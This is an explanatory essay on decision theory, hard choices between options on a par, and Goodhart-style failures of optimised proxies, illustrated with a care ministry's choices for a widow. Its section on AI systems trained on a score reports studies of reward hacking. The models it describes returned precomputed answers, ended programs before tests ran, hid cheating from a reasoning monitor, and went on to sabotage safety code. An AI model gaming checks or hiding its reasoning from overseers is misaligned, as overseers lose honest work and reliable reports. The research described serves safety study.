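Decision theory is the mathematical study of how a person's choices ought to fit her beliefs and preferences. Like the kidney committee's simulation program, it leaves the choice between goals to the people who use it. Its best-known rule is to maximise expected utility. In the modern theory, utility is a way of recording what someone already prefers, though critics of calculation can easily mistake it for something everyone is supposed to want, such as pleasure or money.

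### The expected utility theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem behind this rule in 1944. It is about lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four conditions, or axioms, for a person's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
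- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, this doesn't change when someone mixes both with the same chance of a third outcome.

One can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, if and only if her preferences meet all four conditions. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Her preferences determine the utilities except for their scale and zero point. If a function u describes her preferences in this way, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does.

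Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. A friend offers her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raises the chance of Cardiff until she likes the lottery as much as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has utility 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. These are the same preferences on two scales, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for temperature. On either scale, Bangkok is three times as far above Amsterdam as it is below Cardiff, but it makes no sense to call it four times as good as Amsterdam.

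Her utilities are derived from her preferences, so Bangkok's utility of 0.75 reflects her preference for it over Amsterdam and doesn't explain it. A ministry therefore can't use the theorem to find out what home care is for, because it has to know that, at least roughly, before it has any utilities to maximise.

### What the axioms rule out

A person who wants above all to start a nuclear war can satisfy all four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls decision theory a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. It also notes that a person who maximises utility need not be selfish or care only about results. For example, an assessor who hates lying can count "I lied on the form" as part of an outcome and give that outcome a very low utility.

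She can't treat the ban on lying as absolute, however. Continuity implies that she would accept a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, in exchange for something slightly better. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but most would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill an innocent person, whatever else is at stake, may hold that no benefit could justify any chance of doing so. That view violates the axiom, and it would also rule out driving to work, which carries some chance of killing someone. Weber's value-rational actor, who allows no trade-offs, is in a similar position. The theory is therefore not quite neutral about ends, though it excludes some because of their structure rather than their content.

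Some critics think the theory excludes too little. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people seem to violate Independence. In a version with 100 tickets, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. They then choose between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets paying nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay. Within each choice, those tickets pay the same whichever option a person picks, so by Independence they shouldn't affect the preference.

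One can defend these people by redescribing the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 involves regret, so it is worse than just getting nothing, and once the description includes the regret, the choices are consistent. But if any difference between outcomes can count, some description will make almost any choice look rational. One remedy is to count only the differences that a person may reasonably care about. Somebody then has to judge what is worth caring about, and the four axioms don't specify how.

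### Reasoning about final ends

Decision theory looks like a tidy version of what Horkheimer called subjective reason, since a person brings her ends to it and gets back advice on means. But a theory of how to choose means doesn't imply that reasoning has no other part. Horkheimer's conclusion requires the further claim that nobody can reason about ends. In a review of a book by the philosopher Henry Richardson, Garver lists familiar maxims to this effect, such as that we deliberate only about means, or that reason is the slave of the passions. If they were true, choosing means would be rational but amoral.

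Richardson (1994) argues in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* that people can determine their ends rationally, largely by specification, which means making a vague end more definite. This differs from finding a means to the end or deducing an answer from a rule. To avoid specifying an end arbitrarily, a person should choose the version that best fits all her other ends. Richardson's earlier *Rational Deliberation of Ends* draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom and holds that a trained perception of the situation helps make her aware of those ends.

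Suppose the ministry wants older people to be safe at home. If "safe" means having as few falls as possible, the best plan for the widow may be to keep her in her chair. The assessor sees that this conflicts with another of the ministry's ends, that people live more or less as they like. So she proposes that "safe" mean free from injuries that help could prevent without making people give up what they enjoy. She has changed the end itself and given a reason that the ministry can examine.

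Horkheimer could reply that this is still subjective reason, since the official has only set one end against another. Richardson extends his account to ultimate ends, but testing whether ends fit together seems unlikely to move someone whose ends are few, bad and perfectly consistent. Most people and ministries, though, have many ends that constantly conflict, and specification offers them a good deal of rational criticism. All of it is compatible with the expected utility theorem, because an official who revises her ends has new preferences, and new utilities to represent them.

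### Deriving a threshold

A scoring rule needs both probabilities and utilities, but designers can estimate only the probabilities from past cases. This is clearest in the threshold. Let p be the probability that the widow will need hospital treatment unless she gets level 3 care, and suppose that level 3 care would prevent it. If she gets level 3 care without needing it, the decision is a false positive, with a loss of C_FP. If she needs it and doesn't get it, the decision is a false negative, with a loss of C_FN. Each loss is the difference in utility between the mistake and the right decision in the same circumstances.

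The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, because acting is a mistake only if she didn't need the care. The expected cost of not acting is p × C_FN. The ministry should act when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If r is C_FN divided by C_FP, the threshold is 1/(1 + r). It is 0.2 if a missed case is 4 times as bad as a wasted place, and 0.1 if a missed case is 9 times as bad. One can check the second figure with ten applicants who each have a risk of 0.1. Giving all of them level 3 wastes about nine places and prevents about one missed case, so the ministry breaks even if one missed case is as bad as nine wasted places.

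The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Moving the zero point of the utility scale changes neither cost, and changing the unit multiplies both by the same number, so the threshold reflects the ministry's preferences and not an arbitrary choice of scale. But the ratio can't be estimated from admissions data, however much the ministry collects. Two ministries with identical records and equally good statisticians could reasonably set thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4.

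The theorem also gives a ministry no way to compare one person's losses with another's. A missed case mainly harms the widow, while a wasted place harms a taxpayer or another applicant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two people can make the same choices among lotteries even if one thinks the best outcome is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad. Without further assumptions, their utilities have no common unit. "Nine times as bad" is therefore the ministry's own judgement about how to weigh one person's loss against another's.

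The derivation also assumes that the ministry can afford level 3 for everyone above the threshold. If the number of places is fixed, the cut-off falls where they run out, and the loss from a wasted place is the benefit it would have given the next person in the queue. An official could then truthfully say that nobody chose the threshold, even though it depends on a budget that somebody chose.

### Adding up several aims

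So far the only aim has been to keep people out of hospital. The ministry could add company as a second aim by using multi-attribute utility theory, which the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa did much to develop. An analyst scores each option on each aim from 0 (the worst plausible result) to 1 (the best), then combines the scores. Suppose the ministry can afford one of two plans for the widow. She could have a carer help her dress every morning (the dressing plan), or fewer care visits plus transport to choir rehearsals (the choir plan).

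| Plan | Safety | Company | Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing plan | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Choir plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 |

With these weights the plans tie. If safety gets a weight above 0.7 the dressing plan wins, and below 0.7 the choir plan does.

A weight of 0.7 on safety means that the official is indifferent between a guarantee of the best safety with the worst company and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the best of both and a 30 per cent chance of the worst of both. The weights depend on the scales. If the designers redefine a company score of 1 as seeing people every day instead of twice a week, the same official should give company a larger weight, because going from 0 to 1 is now a bigger improvement. The question "How important is safety compared with company?" therefore has no answer until someone has fixed the worst and best results on each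 scale, and a ministry that collects weights by asking officials this question will get numbers that don't mean much.

When the results are certain and there are three or more aims, adding the weighted scores is legitimate only if the rate at which an official would trade one aim for another does not depend on the level of the rest. For example, the amount of safety she would give up for more company must not depend on how much pain the widow is in. When the results are uncertain, the condition is stricter, and she must be indifferent between two gambles. The first offers an even chance of the best of both aims or the worst of both. The second offers an even chance of perfect safety without company or perfect company without safety. A weighted sum gives both gambles an expected utility of 0.5, whatever the weights. It therefore misrepresents an official who prefers the second gamble because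 she mainly wants to avoid a year with neither, and one who prefers the first because she thinks safety and company are worth little without each other.

Keeney and Raiffa's method can allow for such preferences with an extra term. If s is the safety score and c is the company score, the second official might use 0.5s + 0.2c + 0.3sc, where the last term counts only to the extent that the widow has both. The dressing plan then scores 0.488 and the choir plan 0.565, so the plans no longer tie. The seemingly technical choice between adding and multiplying determines here whether she gets to rehearsals, and it depends on a view about what makes a life go well.

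### Options that nobody can rank

All these methods assume Completeness, the axiom that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The main argument against it is the small-improvement argument. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) illustrates it with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his mother. He thinks neither option is better. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. But suppose he learns that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought. He still has no preference, so the options weren't equally good.

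Let A+ be a slightly improved version of A. The student prefers A+ to A but doesn't prefer A+ to B. If he were indifferent between A and B, Transitivity would require him to prefer A+ to B, so he isn't indifferent between them. He also prefers neither to the other, so his preferences are incomplete.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. On his view, reasons can make both options worth choosing without determining which to choose. Calling options incommensurable in this sense differs from saying that their values share no common unit. Wang points out that a shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Values of different kinds therefore don't always produce incommensurable options, though they can.

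Those who want to keep Completeness have several replies. Many economists hold that a person's preferences are what she chooses, so the student will reveal a preference whatever he does. This makes the axiom true by definition, but it counts even a choice made by coin toss as a preference. Others say the student is merely uncertain which option is better, but he might still be torn if he knew exactly how each would turn out. A third reply is that it may be vague which option is better, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald. This reply is harder to dismiss, because "better overall" is plausibly a vague expression.

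Incomplete preferences also face a practical objection. Suppose the widow already has a slightly improved dressing plan. She agrees to swap it for the choir plan because she has no preference between the two. Later she swaps the choir plan for the original dressing plan, again because she has no preference between them. She now has a plan she thinks worse than the one she started with, although neither swap went against her preferences. She can avoid this by refusing any plan she thinks worse than one she gave up earlier. But then she has to take account of her past choices, which nobody with complete preferences needs to do.

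The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that such options are beyond comparison. In *Human in the Loop!*, she says they are on a par. Options on a par differ in quality, and each is better in some respects. Overall, neither is better and they are not equally good, but they are in the same neighbourhood of value. Her examples include the choice between becoming a physician and an architect.

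Chang distinguishes parity from vagueness and incomparability by how people may respond to each. They may sharpen a vague concept arbitrarily, and they may pick at random between options that can't be compared. When options are on a par, that relation alone never permits them to choose by tossing a coin, though they might have an outside reason to, such as saving time. Wang disagrees. He thinks a coin toss is entirely appropriate when someone can't choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, though it seems unfitting for Sartre's student. If he is right, whether a coin toss is acceptable depends partly on what is at stake, so it is a poor test of how the options compare.

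### Using several utility functions at once

Calculation is still possible when preferences are incomplete. A person can have a set of utility functions instead of one, and prefer one option to another only if every function in the set gives it the higher utility. Wang draws on a model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each have a permissible ranking.

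Suppose the ministry thinks any weight on safety from 0.6 to 0.8 is defensible, with the rest on company. At 0.6, the dressing plan scores 0.56 and the choir plan 0.66. At 0.8, the dressing plan scores 0.68 and the choir plan 0.58. The functions rank the plans differently, so the ministry has no preference between them. It still has none if the dressing plan's safety score rises from 0.8 to 0.85, as one would expect from the small-improvement argument. The dressing plan scores higher on every function only if its safety score rises above about 0.97.

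The same method can give a range of thresholds instead of one. If officials agree that a missed case is between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as a wasted place, the defensible thresholds run from 0.4 down to 0.2. An applicant whose risk is above 0.4 gets level 3 at every ratio in that range, and one whose risk is below 0.2 gets it at none. The widow's risk of 0.38 lies between the two thresholds. The arithmetic therefore didn't require the ministry to refuse her, and an official could reconsider her case without disputing the calculations, though this doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

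Someone must still set the edges of a band and decide why 0.6 is a permissible weight on safety and 0.59 isn't. A wide band also leaves more cases for people to decide. If the functions in the set rank the options differently, the set doesn't show whether the options are on a par, in Chang's sense, or can't be compared at all. Still, a ministry that uses a set has to state how much it is unsure about, whereas with a single weight it can hide this from others and from itself.

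### Chang on two mistakes in AI design

Chang thinks AI designers make two mistakes about values, one of which is to use non-evaluative proxies for evaluative ends. She says machine-learning algorithms are "systematically designed to achieve evaluative ends through non-evaluative criteria" (The Dartmouth, *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values*, 2024). Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* (2025) gives her example of a hiring program that looks for the best candidate by matching applicants' CVs with those of existing staff. The program can mark down good applicants simply because they don't resemble those staff.

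A defender of proxies can say that this employer just chose a bad one. Chang's claim is stronger, since she holds that no non-evaluative proxy can stand in for a value across a wide range of circumstances. To support it, she needs more than examples of failure. She has to show that what makes someone a good employee, or a life a good one, varies from case to case in ways that no fixed list of measurable facts can follow. Particularists believe this, but many philosophers don't. (How much damage an imperfect proxy does once a system optimises it hard is a separate, mathematical question.)

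The other mistake, according to Chang, is to assume that two options can compare in only three ways. A machine will rank one above the other or declare them equal, so it cannot report that they are on a par. Engineers who have to balance several aims typically adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. If the dressing plan and the choir plan are on a par, any single pair of weights will misrepresent how they compare.

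She proposes a remedy for each mistake. Designers should mostly give up non-evaluative proxies and build systems that process evaluative facts, such as a candidate's reliability. They should keep the systems small and specialised, and draw the boundaries between them according to what matters in the decision. The systems should also recognise hard choices and hand them to people.

For home care, evaluative facts would have to include something like "this woman is lonely". A computer can only get that from someone's judgement, perhaps as a box that the assessor ticks. The ministry would then be treating the tick as a sign of loneliness, and a tick can be wrong, careless or strategic. Chang could reply that the system uses what the assessor judged to be true, not the bare fact that she ticked a box. The box would still improve on a form that doesn't ask about company, but it looks like a better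 proxy rather than a way to avoid proxies, and it keeps the assessor's moral judgement in the process.

Chang's view of hard choices also explains why she wants people to make them. When options are on a par, a person can commit to one, which on Chang's account makes it more valuable for that person. The person can also drift, which means choosing an option without committing to it. A machine might predict which option the person would commit to, but the option becomes more valuable only if the person actually commits.

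In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview from February 2026, the interviewer objected that machines would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang answered by comparing the machines to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. None of the choices need be bad, but the child ends up living the parents' version of her life. This is a good answer for decisions about a person's own life, but less clearly so for a bail hearing, where the judge isn't deciding who she herself will become.

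### Wang on identifying and resolving hard choices

Wang accepts that current systems can't deal with hard choices, but thinks Chang hasn't shown why. He complains that she doesn't specify which kind of AI she means or explain why machines must recognise hard choices, when people have long let simpler programs decide without that ability. He also thinks it unhelpful to judge machines by a theory about reasons, since in his view no machine responds to reasons. He starts instead from how optimising systems work, and separates identifying hard choices from resolving them.

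A system that optimises a single weighted total can't identify a hard choice, because a single total puts every pair of options in order. Some systems instead produce a Pareto front, a list of options that can't be improved on one aim without loss on another, but this doesn't identify hard choices either. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be on the front, because choosing either means giving something up, but nobody finds that choice hard. The front can also include two options between which someone is exactly indifferent. It shows that the aims conflict, but not whether one option is better overall.

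One of Wang's examples is a study of how to distribute livers for transplant. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies under seven schemes and recorded deaths, differences between regions and how far the organs had to travel. One policy ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Once such a rule is in place, a computer ranks the patients for each liver automatically. The researchers left policymakers the hard choice among the policies that no other policy beat on every measure.

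Wang gives three reasons why it matters if a system can't identify hard choices. First, if no precise set of weights is correct, nobody can align the system with human values by finding the right one. Second, people may distrust a decision-maker that never treats a choice as hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had chosen without a qualm. Third, a system that learns from people's choices may misread them, because the same choice can have different causes. Someone who bought a ticket to Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it at random, or talked herself into it.

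As a possible solution, Wang suggests a system with several reward models, each with slightly different weights. If all the models score the same option highest, the system ranks that option first, and if they disagree, it reports a hard choice. The reward models play the same role as the set of utility functions in the home-care example. The design suggests that the fault lies in relying on a single function rather than in calculation as such. Wang offers it as a conceptual sketch and hasn't tested whether it would work.

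Wang argues that language models are not a counterexample, because they aren't really choosing, even when their output describes a choice as hard and explains why. He says that a model recommending a holiday in Lisbon has no stake in the trip and is predicting what a decision-maker would say. He applies the same argument to models that act as agents, because he thinks they have the same structure. He also denies that a model faces a hard choice whenever it gives two answers similar probabilities, since this could equally reflect ignorance or a tie.

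Wang's reply is less convincing for a model that a ministry has put in charge of allocating care. Such a model could leave the two plans unranked, still leave them unranked after a small improvement to one, and pass the case to an official. Wang says that behaviour alone can't distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This caution is reasonable, but it applies to people too, and the small-improvement argument itself relies on people's stated preferences. If no pattern of answers could count as identifying a hard choice, his claim that machines can't identify one becomes very difficult to test.

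Wang defines resolving a hard choice as coming to have a preference through deliberation. People do this by reconsidering their aims. He argues that no known system can change its aims in a comparable way, because even systems that modify their own reward functions do so within a framework that people designed for human purposes. He isn't sure anyone should want a system that could. Its aims might drift away from ours and become harder to trace, and some trade-offs should perhaps be made by people, whatever machines can do.

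The alternatives are to pick at random or to ask a person. Wang notes that asking would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, which may face many hard choices on a single journey. A home-care office has more time, though it still has to decide whom to ask. If the dressing plan and the choir plan cost the same and neither is better for the widow, then on Chang's account only the widow can make one of them better, because it is her life. An assessor who commits to the choir on her behalf is doing what the parents did. Choosing whether the widow or her neighbour gets the last level 3 place is different, because neither of them can commit for both.

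## Formal results on optimising a proxy

Even if the ministry has settled its hard choices and knows roughly what it wants from home care, it still has to give its computers a formula, which will probably leave something out or get something wrong. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, suggests that this is a problem for applying decision theory, because maximising a proxy for utility can do harm. Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to work out when it does harm, and how much.

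### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart made the remark behind Goodhart's law in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it in order to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the more familiar version, about measures that people use as targets. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail like this:

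- Regressional: anyone who picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors. A coach who chooses basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit is a poor guide to the damage a hurricane will do.
- Causal: someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't carry over to the goal. A teacher who alters her pupils' marks has taught them nothing.
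- Adversarial: people with aims of their own respond to the proxy. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, people bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones.

These types often occur together. An assessor who ticks a false box to raise the widow's score is an adversarial case, and a hospital that lowers its admissions by turning older patients away is a causal case.

### Choosing by a noisy score

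The regressional kind is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a computer compares a great many care plans. Each has a true value G, which nobody can observe, and a score M = G + e, where e is an error independent of G. Let G and e both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0. The expected true value of a plan that scores m is then

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)).

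If the true value and the error both have variance 1, a plan that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, because it is more likely to be a good plan with some luck than a superb plan with none. If the error has variance 4, the expected true value is only 0.6.

The ministry will usually be disappointed with the plan it picks, but it should still pick the one with the highest score. With equal variances, a plan that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this kind of disappointment, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' theorem shows how far to discount each score. Both are right, since halving every score corrects the ministry's expectations without changing the ranking. The ranking changes only if some scores are noisier than others. A plan that scores 4 with error variance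 4 has an expected true value of 0.8, so it is a worse choice than one that scores 3 with error variance 1.

### When large errors are common

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution, but in a heavy-tailed one their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, which can remove the gain from selection altogether. As a crude example, suppose a data fault adds 100 to the score of one plan in a million, at random, and every other score is exact. Plans in the top thousandth have an average true value of about 3.4, and hardly any of them are there because of a fault. But if the ministry takes only the top one in a million, all of them are there because of a fault, and their average true value is 0, the same as for plans chosen at random.

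Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the error is independent of the true value and has a tail that is heavy in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and that the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the ministry raises the score a plan must reach, the expected true value of the plans that reach it then approaches the average true value of all plans. This is because an extremely high score usually comes from only one of its two parts, the true value or the error, and here that part is almost always the error. If the error instead has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the required score rises.

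Selection can also become harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) consider plans with true values between 0 and 1 and errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. A poor plan needs a larger error than a good plan to clear a high bar, and with a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. So among the plans that clear the bar, the worse ones tend to have higher scores. As the bar rises, their expected true value increases, then drops sharply back towards the average of all plans.

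El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be in such cases. If the score's correlation with the true value is ρ, selecting less than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the ministry can safely reject only about half of them. With 0.99 it can safely take the top 14 per cent, and to take the top 1 per cent it needs a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is far looser when the errors are normally distributed. By their approximation for that case, a score with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until the ministry is choosing about one option in 50 billion.

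These results mostly assume that the proxy's error is unrelated to the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When true value and error are both normally distributed and the true value varies more, selecting on the score still raises the true value. But the paper also constructs a case in which the worst options tend to have the largest errors. Selection then drives the true value down to its minimum, faster if the error's tail is lighter. Home care could resemble this case. If isolated people are less likely to reach hospital after a fall, a care plan that leaves them alone will score well on hospital admissions partly because it is bad for them.

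A proxy therefore stays useful under strong selection if its errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, or if the true value has a heavier tail than the errors, which means a few options really are far better than the rest. The ministry can seldom check either condition directly, because it cannot observe the true value.

The system can, however, choose less aggressively. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, recommend research on designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options. In the example with the data fault, a random pick from the top thousandth has an expected true value of about 3.4 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a fault. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable AI agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless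 the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, however, maximising some proxy with little such information will improve on present conditions.

### Leaving something out

The home-care form leaves out company altogether, which is a more systematic fault than noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies of this kind. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point she can have more of one attribute only by accepting less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. She gives a machine a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one, and the machine gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

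Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy further.

Suppose the widow gets ten hours of care a week. Carers spend v hours on tasks they record, such as washing and dressing, and c hours on attention that nobody records. The proxy is v. The true value is √v + √c, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before.

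| Recorded tasks (v) | Unrecorded attention (c) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If a manager starts with one recorded hour and asks for more, the widow's life improves until she reaches five hours. A pilot study that stopped there would show the proxy and the true value rising together. At seven hours she has lost little of that improvement, but at ten she is worse off than she was at one, even though the proxy has risen throughout.

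Pushing an ignored attribute to its minimum does not always lose much value. If recorded tasks mattered ten times as much, so that the true value were 10√v + √c, spending all ten hours on them would give 31.6, close to the 31.8 from the best possible split.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising a proxy can cause an arbitrarily large loss of value. First, for any chosen level of value, however low, moving far enough from the present state in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns or rising costs tend to make this true. Second, an attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough. Full optimisation then ends below the chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the machine uses.

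The ten hours of care don't meet the condition about the floor. Attention can't fall below zero, so maximising v can't push the true value below 3.16. The result would be different if neglect became worse without limit as attention approached zero, as it would if the true value were √v + ln c. An even split would then give 3.85, cutting attention to 36 seconds a week would give −1.44, and further cuts would keep lowering the value without limit.

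The theorem relies heavily on a trade-off between the attributes the proxy includes and those it omits. A carer who chats with a widow while helping her dress provides both at once, so more recorded time may also mean more company. The theorem also depends on the machine optimising until it can do no better. Most ministries run out of money or interest well before that point, but software that searches through plans automatically may not stop so soon.

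### Counting everything, but wrongly

Cross and colleagues report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy might instead include them all in a simplified form. Cross and colleagues therefore study proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade one thing off against another at the wrong rate. They show that optimising such a proxy can lead to any outcome on the Pareto front, even one that people think is terrible.

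Every way of using all ten hours of care is on the front, including the one with no attention, and an ordinary proxy can lead to that split. If the ministry awards three points for each recorded hour and one for each hour of attention, the highest total comes from ten recorded hours. The true value is then 3.16, the same as if the formula had left out attention. The proxy 2√v + √c also gives recorded tasks too much weight, but its highest score comes from eight recorded hours and two hours of attention, with a true value of 4.24. A formula that simply adds up points leaves out diminishing returns, and in this example including them matters more than getting the weights right.

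A proxy can have high average accuracy and still lead to disaster when optimised. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where two switches can be in four combined positions, one of which makes two trains collide. A proxy can agree exactly with people's values on the other three positions and still rank the collision highest. They prove that in a world that varies continuously, such proxies exist however small the permitted disagreement with people's values. But they stress that this shows only that disastrous proxies exist, and that the one in their proof is not natural. The probability of ending up with such a proxy depends on how people choose or train proxies, which the theorem doesn't cover.

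### Remedies that need someone to look

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that certain restrictions make optimisation safe under some extra assumptions, including that value has no increasing returns. One restriction is to hold every attribute left out of the proxy at its present level, so that any gain in a suitably designed proxy is a gain in true value. The ministry could tell carers to keep attention at five hours, but somebody would have to start recording attention to enforce this.

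The ministry could also keep revising the proxy, but this doesn't protect against a machine that destroys resources for tiny gains. The only safe course with such a machine is to switch it off at once. If the machine wastes nothing, the ministry can ensure improvement by counting whichever attributes currently matter most and changing the list before the machine goes too far. With seven hours spent on recorded tasks and three on attention, another hour of tasks would add about 0.18 to the true value and another hour of attention about 0.27, so the ministry should start rewarding attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two methods. At each step, the machine trades off only the attributes that currently matter most and least, and holds the rest fixed. They prove that this eventually reaches the best possible state.

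All of this assumes that someone can see how the attributes outside the proxy are changing and tell which now matters most. In home care, the assessor is well placed to do that, so the theorems are a reason for the ministry to keep consulting her after it adopts the formula.

### AI systems trained on a score

AI developers face the same difficulty when they train language models. They commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings of answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple example of how this can fail. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

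Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. Their guarantee for light-tailed errors may still not apply, because they think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that a trained system doesn't fully satisfy even its written objective, which is at best a proxy for the real goal.

Programming tasks show the problem more clearly, because the score often depends only on whether the code passes automatic tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a model that was asked to write a fast program but instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting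 Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned during training to end its program before the tests could run. A second model caught much of this by reading the first one's written reasoning. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, and trained hard on that penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the absence of suspicious reasoning was no longer a useful sign of honest work.

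Such training can also affect behaviour that the score doesn't cover. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious requests and to sabotage code meant for safety research. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but problems remained when it worked as a programming agent. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly didn't develop the other bad behaviour. The researchers chose tasks because they were open to cheating, so the experiment shows that a bad proxy can have these wider effects, but not how often it does.

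### Lost value and lost judgement

The ministry can use a proof to work out how much value it stands to lose under certain assumptions about its errors, resources and aims, but it has to check for itself whether those assumptions hold. A proof also can't show whether anyone has stopped exercising moral judgement. Moving from an even split to ten recorded hours lowers the true value from 4.47 to 3.16 whether the manager has undergone value capture and believes the widow is doing very well, or sees what is happening and objects every week. If the ministry's formula were exactly √v + √c, maximising it would lose no value, even if nobody there ever thought again about what care is for.

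## Studies of whether scores measure what matters

The harm a proxy does depends on its errors, which a ministry can learn about only by comparing the proxy with other evidence. Psychologists and educational testers have long made such comparisons because they cannot observe intelligence or reading ability directly. Researchers have since applied their methods to automated scores and found some large errors that ordinary accuracy tests had missed.

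### How researchers test a measure

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain these methods to computer scientists. They use the word "construct" for something people can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Examples are a teacher's effectiveness, a defendant's risk of reoffending and a person's social and economic position. Anyone who uses income to measure social and economic position assumes that the two are correlated. They often are, but income will understate the position of an artist with a large inheritance and small earnings.

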